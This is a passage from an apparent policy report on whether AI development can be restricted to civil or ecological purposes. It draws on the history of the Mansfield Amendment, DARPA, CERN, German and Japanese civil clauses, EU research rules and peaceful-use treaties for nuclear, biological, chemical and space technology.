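Nobody has yet compared companies inside the mission with similar ones outside it, so the size and direction of its effect on the race remain uncertain. The mission seems most likely to intensify the race slightly, because the companies gain data, partners and customers and give up little. A government that wanted to slow the race could make the same data and contracts conditional on slower training or outside inspection. This would be difficult for Genesis, because the companies it would have to restrain donate so much of its computing power.

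### Does the language of national leadership speed up the race?

The order that created the Genesis Mission opens by describing "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of the Interior, whose department contributes water forecasts and conservation data, presented even this work as a way to help win the global AI race. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Program (Section 6) also grew partly out of fear of a foreign rival.

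Such language could make rivals more hostile, which raises the risk of disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Leadership missions also tend to be secretive. Part of Genesis concerns nuclear weapons, and its platform strictly limits who may see data and models. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy about capabilities makes it harder for rivals to agree on a common pace.

However, the rhetoric probably accounts for little of the present speed. American developers were racing long before November 2025, and China had adopted AI Plus that August. The countries in Ergas's comparison that sought strategic leadership also spent the most on defence, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the rivalry behind it.

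The language probably has more effect on regulation. A president who has promised to win a race will find it awkward to slow the country's leading companies, and those companies can quote the promise when they lobby against restrictions. If American military programmes were harder to end than civilian ones in the 1980s, an AI mission described as a matter of national survival would be even harder to end.

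A purpose clause can set a goal other than national leadership. Only one country can lead, but every country can benefit from a treatment for childhood cancer or a sea cleared of plastic, whoever achieves it. Such a goal lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because the losers share in the success. Companies would still have a commercial reason to hurry, but governments would have less reason to push them.

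## Case histories: research money tied to military or civil purposes

The ecological law imagined in Section 1 has a real counterpart in the history of AI, but the required purpose was military. From the 1960s to the 1990s, most of the money for American AI research came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In November 1969, the US Congress's *Public Law 91-121* barred the department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

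The sentence became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after the senator who sponsored it. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War, when many Americans worried that the military dominated university science. The aim was probably more to get civilian science out of the Pentagon than to make science more military.

### The review of 6,600 projects

The Pentagon told its services and agencies to write a statement of military relevance for every research project and to end those that failed the test. Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check how they had carried out the order. The table uses figures from GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*.

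| Body | Projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |
| ARPA | about 400 | 0 | 0% |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million that year, about 2% of the department's basic research funds. The eventual loss was larger, because most projects ran for years and would probably have been renewed.

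Reviewers mostly rejected work that belonged to a civilian agency or was too far from any application. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay because most sailors didn't serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects and a study of whistling swans that was meant to help aircraft avoid the birds. The Army stopped paying for some pure mathematics.

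Nobody had defined "direct and apparent", and a senior Pentagon official told the auditors that there should be no specific criteria. Reviewers therefore disagreed widely. The Navy's first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 general physics projects, but their superiors raised the number to 47. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official reinstated 73 of them. The official argued that the reviewers came from other fields and had missed possible uses in communications and surveillance.

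ARPA required only that each project have at least one military application. Its director said the agency had already turned its research towards defence in 1967 and 1968, before the amendment. GAO doubted some of the results. One project, expected to cost about $9.6 million, was developing computer methods for behavioural scientists to store data, analyse it and build models. ARPA justified the project by listing military uses, which were harbour maps, spare-parts inventories, the study of why a few fighter pilots shoot down most of the enemy aircraft, and plans for dropping safe-conduct passes over enemy territory.

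Each of these uses was plausible. Such a list is easy to write for a general tool, but a biologist who studies swans has few applications to name. A rule that requires only one permitted application therefore favours general-purpose technology. If the law required an ecological purpose, a frontier developer could list many more uses than ARPA did.

### Two descriptions of the same work

Officials in the military services told GAO that nearly any project could count as relevant if someone used the right phrases. The Navy gave its reviewers a category for projects whose title or stated objective failed the relevance test but could be revised to pass it. Some programme managers expected that they would only have to rewrite project descriptions, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right.

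Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, examined all 111 defence contracts active at Stanford University in February 1971. They found that the amendment had led the military to describe the work's relevance more carefully but had not significantly changed the work itself. Most of the contracts were older than the amendment and, in their view, already met its test. Their sample excluded any contracts the amendment had ended before February 1971, so they may have underestimated its effect.

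Their examples also show that a military description of university research can be accurate. The Navy was supporting a particle accelerator at Stanford although most of the physics had no apparent military use. It wanted the refrigeration technology, which could make radar and electronic warfare equipment more compact. By contrast, the Army had filed a Stanford researcher's work on amorphous semiconductors, whose atoms are arranged irregularly, as a contribution to night-vision devices, and the researcher objected that no such connection existed.

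In both cases the researcher and the funder had different purposes for the same work. A purpose clause for AI would therefore have to specify whose purpose counts. Engineers might hope to model the climate while their investors hope to automate offices, and each group could truthfully give its own purpose for the same training run.

### Dilution and displacement

The strict wording applied to only one year's money. In October 1970, the US Congress replaced it with *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which required research to have a "potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. Negotiators from the House of Representatives had wanted no such rule because they thought narrow readings of relevance were harming basic research, according to Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*. Mansfield considered the new wording worse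 than nothing because it let the department alone decide which research was useful to it. The proposals in Section 3 that let AI developers declare their own purposes have the same weakness.

In the 1970 law, Congress also urged that a larger share of support for basic research go through the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency. According to the National Research Council, much of the basic computing research that ARPA had funded did move to the NSF. Mansfield presumably welcomed this displacement, because the work continued under a civilian funder.

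Physicists fared worse. Between 1969 and 1970 the NSF's budget rose by $16.2 million, while the other three main funders of university physics, including the Defense Department, cut theirs by $51.3 million.

The cuts continued long after Congress relaxed the amendment's rule. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) find that defence funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Because reviewers had disqualified only about 2% of the basic research budget, the rule itself can explain little of this fall. The paper attributes it to political pressures more generally.

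Early-career scientists with defence funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. If a purpose mandate had the same effect on university AI research today, some of the researchers would probably join the frontier developers. The Pentagon soon wanted the scientists back, and its advisory Defense Science Board set up a summer study on how to revive their interest in defence problems. The board blamed the estrangement on Vietnam and, to a lesser extent, on the amendment.

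### AI under pressure to be useful

AI fared better than physics in the 1970s. The National Research Council found that ARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, the three main university centres, did not "cease or even diminish much". But ARPA now required researchers, who had been largely free to follow their own ideas, to write interim reports, show tangible results and justify their programmes by immediate military use. Time horizons shortened across government research, especially in defence.

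The amendment did not cause all of this. Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office in 1969 and gave AI its own line in the budget, which exposed it to more scrutiny. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's research council. A Pentagon panel then raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. George Heilmeier, who came from industry, ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977 and pressed AI researchers to produce something useful.

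Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. Saul Amarel, who later headed DARPA's computing office, thought Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States. The Nixon administration also pushed the NSF, which the amendment didn't cover, towards research on specific national problems. That suggests much of the shift would have happened without the amendment.

DARPA's work on speech recognition shows how pressure for results could cut research short. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to building a system that could understand continuous speech. According to the National Research Council, the system had to recognise 1,000 words from a few speakers, without background noise. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers judged the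 programme a failure, and the agency cancelled a planned second phase.

DARPA's withdrawal may have slowed speech recognition research, but did not stop it. IBM continued the work, and DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984. Two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers worked at IBM before founding Dragon Systems, which released a general-purpose dictation program in 1997.

### The Strategic Computing Program

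In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion to it over ten years, about 60% of it for industry. Japan's government had begun its "Fifth Generation" computer project a year earlier, and many Americans feared that Japan would take over the computer industry as it had taken much of the car market. DARPA set three military goals: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a battle management system for the Navy.

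The programme thus had a much more specific purpose than the amendment had required. It also came with much more money, according to the National Research Council's figures for federal AI research.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 94 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
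| Applied share | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Total without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |

Applied research tripled and basic research nearly doubled, so the emphasis on military use did not shrink the rest of the field. It gave officials a reason to ask Congress for more money, and part of the increase went to the open-ended work that the amendment had made hard to defend. The split between basic and applied research is approximate, because DARPA budgeted the whole programme as applied research and the National Research Council considers such categories somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

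The military goals required general advances. To build the pilot's assistant or the self-driving vehicle, researchers needed faster computers and better machine vision, language understanding and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). DARPA listed these advances among the programme's main aims. An ecological mandate could work the same way if a government set a goal such as automated management of a national park and then paid for whatever general capability seemed necessary.

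The programme also drew private investors into AI. Several firms sold expensive computers designed for LISP, the field's main programming language, until cheaper workstations ruined that market. Commercial contractors had trouble meeting the programme's most visible milestones, and buyers began to doubt expert systems. Federal interest in high-performance computing then moved from AI to problems such as weather prediction. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that even DARPA veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. Technical disappointment and the collapsing market held AI back more than the Mansfield Amendment had.

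The diluted test allowed other parts of DARPA to fund research with only indirect connections to defence. From 1978, for example, the agency paid for university research on chip design and let the researchers publish. The programme contributed to Sun Microsystems' workstations and to simpler, faster processors that several companies sold commercially.

### CERN's ban on military work

Other institutions have used purpose rules to keep the military out. The 1953 convention that founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, states that the organisation shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. The publication rule helps to enforce the ban on military work, because a laboratory that has to share its results is of little use for secret weapons research.

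CERN therefore turns away military contracts, but its member states never had to give up military research. Britain was testing hydrogen bombs by 1957 and France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, both using national laboratories. The clause binds only CERN, unlike the peaceful-use treaties in Section 7, which bind states. It also cannot restrict how others use CERN's results. Armies, for example, use the World Wide Web, whose software CERN released to everyone in 1993.

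The clause in CERN's convention that bars military work and requires publication is still in force after seven decades. All the member states would have to agree to change it, and none has had much reason to try, since they can do military research elsewhere and particle physics doesn't depend on weapons work. An international AI laboratory with the same clause would be in a harder position, because its general-purpose models would have obvious military uses and publishing its methods would help less advanced developers catch up.

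### Civil clauses at German universities

A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) commits a German university to research for civil or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986, and dozens of other institutions followed. Most are in university charters or mission statements and contain no penalties. A university may refuse a contract to develop a weapon, but a contract for better sensors or materials is harder to judge. The German constitution protects freedom of research, which gives a professor who wants such a contract an argument against the clause.

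In 2013 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that at least 22 German universities and research institutes had received a total of more than $10 million from the US Defense Department since 2000. Much of the money was for basic research, so whether it breached a civil clause depended on whose purpose counted, the researcher's or the funder's, as it had at Stanford.

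Germany's military research didn't depend on these universities, because the armed forces could turn to their own two universities, the German Aerospace Center and several institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large organisation for applied research. When Karlsruhe's university merged with a national research centre in 2009, the centre's commitment to peaceful purposes continued to cover only its own part of the new institute.

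State governments have both imposed and removed civil clauses. North Rhine-Westphalia wrote a commitment to peaceful aims into its higher education law in 2014, and a new government repealed it in 2019. Bavaria went further than repeal in 2024 with a law to support the armed forces. The law forbids universities to restrict their own research to civil uses and permits the military use of their results.

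### The Science Council of Japan

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that they would never engage in research for war. It repeated the declaration in 1967, after it emerged that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. These statements had no legal force, but for decades most Japanese universities avoided military research.

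In 2015 the Ministry of Defense began offering grants for basic research that might be useful for defence. The council reaffirmed its earlier statements in 2017, criticised the scheme for letting the government intervene too much in research, and asked universities to screen applications. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up a grant for work on reducing the friction of ships' hulls.

University applications to the scheme fell from 58 in 2015 to 12 in 2018, while applications from companies rose from 29 to 49. University applications had already dropped to 23 in 2016, so the council can't have caused the whole decline, although its members were debating the issue in public by then. The ministry also expanded the scheme from ¥300 million to ¥11 billion between 2015 and 2017, which probably attracted companies. Even so, the figures are consistent with universities withdrawing and others taking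 the money.

The council's position has since softened. In 2022 its president told the government that it was difficult to sort research simply into dual-use and other kinds. University applications for the ministry's grants have recovered. In 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the council from a government body into a separate corporation. The council never had its own money to replace those grants, so every university that refused them bore the cost itself.

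### The EU's civil-only rule

The EU's research programmes are the largest funder in this group with a civil purpose clause. The clause in Horizon Europe's founding law excludes weapons, but evaluators can accept a drone for inspecting bridges even if an army might later buy it. They judge the use that applicants propose, so the outcome depends on how applicants describe their project, as it did under ARPA's test.

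The EU funds the excluded military research and development through a separate budget, the European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for 2021–2027. The civil rule therefore keeps military work out of one budget without limiting what Europe as a whole develops.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Commission began to question even this separation. In 2024 it published options for supporting dual-use research. In 2025 it proposed opening the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that backs start-ups, to defence companies. It also proposed letting the next programme fund dual-use work more widely, but the European Parliament wants that programme to remain civilian (Section 5). The civil-only rule still applies to most current Horizon Europe projects.

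Bavaria's law also followed the invasion, and Japan's government expanded its defence research as it grew more worried about China and North Korea. In each case, politicians came to see a rule against military work as a handicap against a rival. An AI purpose mandate would face this pressure from the start, since rivalry with China is already the main argument against slowing American developers. CERN's clause has been easier to keep because it puts its members at little disadvantage against rivals.

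## Case histories: treaties that allow a technology only for peaceful purposes

A treaty can bind rival states to the same purpose at the same time, which none of the research rules in Section 6 could do. Since the 1950s governments have agreed on peaceful-use clauses for nuclear energy, biology, chemistry and outer space, with mixed results. Nearly every country has joined the main nuclear treaty, but the Soviet Union broke the biological one on an industrial scale.

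### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The American government reported in 1946 that nuclear power and nuclear weapons need much the same technology, as Miller (2017) recalls in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Both power and weapons can involve enrichment, which raises the share of uranium atoms that split easily, or reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%.

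In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology share it for civilian use. Under this policy, called Atoms for Peace, buyers promised not to turn what they received into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that buyers kept their promises. But early pledges usually covered only what the supplier had delivered, so a government that promised to use an imported reactor peacefully could build a second one itself without promising anything about its use.

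The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, closed this gap for its members. Members without nuclear weapons may not make "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material in all their civilian facilities. In return, the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes". The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons and promise only to negotiate on disarmament.

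The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans an object more than a purpose, despite its reputation as a peaceful-use treaty. Its ban on "other nuclear explosive devices" covers even a bomb for digging a canal, which American and Soviet engineers were seriously studying at the time. Yet a member without nuclear weapons may use a reactor to power a military submarine. Inspectors therefore spend their time measuring uranium and plutonium and seldom have to decide what a government intends.

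The peaceful-use clause has caused more argument when the permitted technology brings a country close to a bomb. Members disagree about whether their "inalienable right" includes enrichment and reprocessing. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls these processes a "technical chokepoint to the bomb" and describes American attempts to keep them from spreading. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling the technology to countries that didn't already have it, but the suppliers could not agree. The Obama administration then tried to persuade individual customers to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates gave up both in 2009 in exchange for American cooperation, and Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes a similar agreement with Taiwan.

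### India's peaceful explosion

India never joined the NPT, so its peaceful-use promises were of the older kind. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor called CIRUS, which India built at Trombay and which started up in 1960. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on ordinary uranium. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes both suppliers' safeguards as weak.

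The American contract allowed India to use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". It didn't specify whether an explosion could be peaceful. The CIRUS reactor could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to declassified documents described in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

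Canada learned in 1968 that India might be working on a nuclear device. Indian officials insisted that they could use the plutonium for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. The State Department (1970) disagreed, writing in a September telegram that the technology of peaceful explosives was "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons" and that India could not use American help to develop such explosives, regardless of the stated reason. The United States gave India a written warning that year, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India.

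India had never accepted the suppliers' reading, so these warnings did not settle the matter. In February 1972 State Department analysts predicted that India would call a device "peaceful" and claim it was consistent with the agreements. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised the work that September, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*, and a team of about 75 scientists and engineers began to design the device. They detonated it under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS.

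The same day, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) reviewed the record for a colleague in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. Gandhi had said a year earlier that India was studying peaceful uses, "including the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives". Schneider found "no dissimulation" in such statements. Under the ecological law imagined in Section 1, a developer could make much the same claim about a frontier model, and its lawyers could also say they had never hidden their interpretation.

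In a 2006 report, which Dawn covered, the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione noted that India now admitted it had been testing a weapon design. The admission made little practical difference, since India had already tested several more weapons in 1998 and announced that it was a nuclear power.

### The suppliers tighten their rules

Canada reacted first to India's test. *Permit cancelled* (The Press, 1975) reported from Gandhi's answer to parliament that Canada had cancelled an export permit, and Canada soon stopped all nuclear trade with India. The Soviet Union then supplied the reactor fuel and equipment that Canada was withholding. The Soviets had quietly tried to talk India out of the test but valued the relationship too much to punish India afterwards. France, another supplier, also reconsidered its cooperation. *Confidential Note from Pierre Laurent to the French Foreign Minister*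 (Laurent, 1974) suggested new guarantees for French exports.

So one angry supplier could do little on its own. In June 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well, according to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). The main exporters began to meet as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and drew up common guidelines. Canada wanted these to be binding and proposed changing "should" to "shall" throughout the text, according to a British file summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023).

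The important change was that exporting countries stopped relying on promises about individual items. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992, 18 years after India's test. Canada also stopped commercial reprocessing at home, and NB Media Co-op's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024) says this unofficial ban remains in place.

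Suppliers resented losing business under the stricter rules. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* argues that American firms lose customers to foreign competitors with deliberately lax standards, and that fewer countries then adopt good practices. In 2008 the Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on full inspection at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner. India had used a peaceful reactor to make a bomb, but the exemption let it buy nuclear fuel and reactors again while keeping its weapons.

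### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India may have been unusual. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied how often civilian help leads to weapons, using more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This was true even of help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists. Gartzke and Kroenig report that Brown and Kaplow found the same effect for technical aid from the IAEA.

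Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own research is narrower and concerns the supply of enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If only this help is dangerous, suppliers can withhold it and keep selling ordinary reactors. But if Fuhrmann is right that no civilian help is safe, the bargain behind Atoms for Peace was a mistake. It is also hard to tell whether cooperation agreements cause proliferation, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign them.

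Miller asked instead whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The data cover every country in each year from 1954 to 2000, and the comparison of successful programmes runs to the present.

| Measure | With nuclear power | Without nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working power reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
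| Yearly chance of starting one, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The two yearly comparisons give opposite results because so few countries ever started a weapons programme. The percentages are based on one programme started in a country with a working power reactor, or four if reactors under construction count. When Miller allowed for differences in wealth and industry, countries with nuclear power still had 40% higher odds of starting by the second measure, but chance could easily explain this. Industrialised countries had about seven times the odds of other countries. The comparison of successful programmes is just as sensitive to individual cases. If North Korea, which briefly had a power reactor under construction, moves to the other group, the success rates become 50% with nuclear power and 29%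 without.

Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons to how other governments responded. A power programme attracts foreign spies and inspectors, and it gives other governments leverage. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a country caught building a bomb risked losing its fuel. In the 1970s the United States used such pressure to block or restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

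A government that wanted to avoid all this was better off without a nuclear power programme. In 1983 the CIA thought that an Iraqi bomb depended on Iraq buying a large foreign reactor soon. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended its weapons programme in 1991.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they count different things. Fuhrmann includes training and research reactors, which give a country skills at little cost. Miller leaves out research reactors such as CIRUS. A research reactor can produce plutonium without making anyone's electricity depend on foreign fuel, so its supplier has less leverage. Peaceful-use clauses seem to have worked best where the permitted use made a country dependent on others who cared whether it kept its promise.

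### Biological and chemical weapons: a ban by purpose

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons come closer to a true purpose mandate than the NPT. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the type and quantity fit the purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

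A list of banned substances would have been simpler to apply but easy to evade. Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, which were on no international list until after one poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The convention covered them all along because they had no permitted purpose. A list would also have harmed legitimate industry. Factories use phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, to make plastics, and waterworks use chlorine.

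The reference to types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory can justify a small amount of anthrax for testing a vaccine, but not a tonne of it. An AI law could similarly require the type and size of a training run to be justified by its declared purpose. A developer that declared a rainfall model would struggle to justify using 10²⁶ operations to train it. The test would fail for a general assistant, though, because its developer could truthfully say that more training made it better at every permitted task.

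**The Soviet programme.** The Biological Weapons Convention did not set up an inspectorate. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and caused at least 66 deaths, which officials blamed on tainted meat.

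Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme in 1992. Some of its scientists later said that they had assumed the United States was cheating too. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but it could not prove this to them without inspections. Without verification, the purpose clause did not remove the fear that drives a race, and it gave the Soviet Union a cover story.

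Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried for years to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose biotechnology companies' secrets. AI developers could object to inspections of their laboratories on the same grounds, and they would be partly right.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their weapons stocks and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit both. The treaty lists chemicals only to guide inspections. The ban itself is defined by the general purpose criterion, which depends on a chemical's intended use. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons, which were also the last of the about 72,000 tonnes declared worldwide.

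Inspectors have not caught every violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stock, and the next year Britain blamed it for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site, but none has ever done so.

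Inspection doesn't fully explain why the chemical weapons ban has a better record than the biological one. Governments signed the chemical convention after the Cold War, when armies with nuclear weapons and precision bombs had little need for nerve gas. The Soviet Union broke the biological ban during the Cold War, when its leaders expected to have to fight. Still, outsiders couldn't verify the destruction of any declared stockpile under the biological treaty, and that alone makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

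### Space: from "peaceful" to "non-aggressive"

In space law, governments reinterpreted the peaceful-purposes clause without rewording it. The American law that created NASA in 1958 devoted space activities to "peaceful purposes". The United States was already developing satellites to photograph Soviet missile bases, so it needed a definition that allowed them. In 1962 Senator Albert Gore Sr. told the United Nations that peaceful meant "non-aggressive and beneficial". On this reading, an army may use a satellite for anything short of unlawful force.

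Soviet diplomats at first called American spy satellites espionage and wanted to outlaw them. They dropped the demand in 1963, after the Soviet Union had begun flying its own. Both superpowers now benefited from a loose reading of "peaceful purposes", and no other country could insist on a strict one.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases and weapons tests there. The only weapons it bans from orbit are nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Armies now depend on satellites for navigation, communication and targeting, and few governments consider this a breach.

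Japan held to the strict meaning for longer. In 1969 its parliament resolved that the country would use space only for peaceful purposes, which ministers took to mean non-military ones. After a North Korean missile flew over Japan in 1998, the government ordered its own observation satellites and described them as serving disaster relief as well as security. A 2008 law then allowed the use of space for defence. Pressure from rivals weakened the clause, as it did the civil-only research rules in Section 6.

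The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows that drafters could have been more exact. It also says "peaceful purposes only", but adds a ban on "any measure of a military nature" and lets members inspect each other's stations at any time. It has held ever since, though armies have little use for Antarctica, whereas satellites were too valuable to give up.

The looser meaning of "peaceful" did some good because it allowed spy satellites, which a strict reading would have outlawed. The United States and the Soviet Union used these satellites to check each other's compliance with their 1972 agreement to limit long-range missile launchers.

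### Verification, chokepoints and switching purpose

| Field | Verification | Physical chokepoint | Switching to a forbidden purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA inspectors measure material | Enriched uranium and separated plutonium | Slow without enrichment or reprocessing, much faster with them |
| Biological | No inspectorate | Almost none, since germs multiply | Quick for a skilled laboratory |
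| Chemical | Inspectors visit declared sites | Some ingredients and specialised plants | Possible, but an army needs tonnes |
| Space | States watch each other's satellites | Rockets and launch sites | Often immediate, since one satellite can serve both purposes |

A chokepoint makes verification easier because inspectors know what to look for and can often ignore motives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for instance, capped enrichment at 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors. To check this, inspectors only had to measure the uranium. The agreement held as long as its main parties supported it, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year after the United States withdrew in 2018.

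Training a frontier model, like making nuclear fuel, depends on scarce equipment. For AI, that equipment is the chips that the treaties in Section 3 would put under supervision. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, regard the chip supply chain as one of the main advantages in governing AI, in contrast to algorithms and data, which people can easily copy, share and steal. A finished model is more like a culture of germs than nuclear fuel, because one copy is enough to make any number of others.

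Even a specialised AI model can be very easy to switch to another purpose. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had software that designed possible medicines and avoided toxic ones. As an experiment, they set it to favour toxicity instead. Within hours it produced about 40,000 candidate toxins, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules that it predicted to be deadlier. Making the molecules would still take chemists, ingredients and a laboratory, and the chemical treaty applies at that stage. But the software itself would have been legal under a mandate that allowed only narrow medical AI.

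AI also lacks a number that separates permitted from forbidden use as clearly as enrichment levels of 5% and 90% do for uranium. A power station can run on fuel that cannot explode, so the nuclear ban barely restricts it. Nobody has shown that climate research or office work stops benefiting from better models at some level below the frontier. Legislators could still limit training computation, but they would have to decide how much civilian benefit to give up.

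### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Emery-Xu and colleagues make a qualified case for copying the nuclear approach. In their view, a non-proliferation regime combined with norms about use is the only multilateral arrangement that has a strong historical precedent for governing a powerful military technology, so it may be a necessary foundation for governing AI. The nuclear record partly supports them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and North Korea, which had joined the NPT, withdrew before it tested one.

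Their objections are just as substantial. Specialists handle uranium, whereas billions of people will use AI, often on ordinary devices. States also resist inspection more when a weapon depends on secrecy. Inspectors can count shells without making them less effective, but if they list a country's cyberweapons, its enemies can learn which vulnerabilities to repair. Henry Kissinger and two co-authors wrote in 2021 that no earlier technology had been at once dual-use, easily spread and potentially very destructive. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that some biotechnology comes close, but the history of the ban on biological weapons offers little reassurance.

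The most serious objection is that IAEA inspections constrain mostly regional powers, and the great powers have never accepted anything as intrusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The major powers that agreed to give up biological and chemical weapons in the treaties above could fall back on nuclear weapons, their own or an ally's. American and Chinese leaders may not believe anything could substitute for frontier AI.

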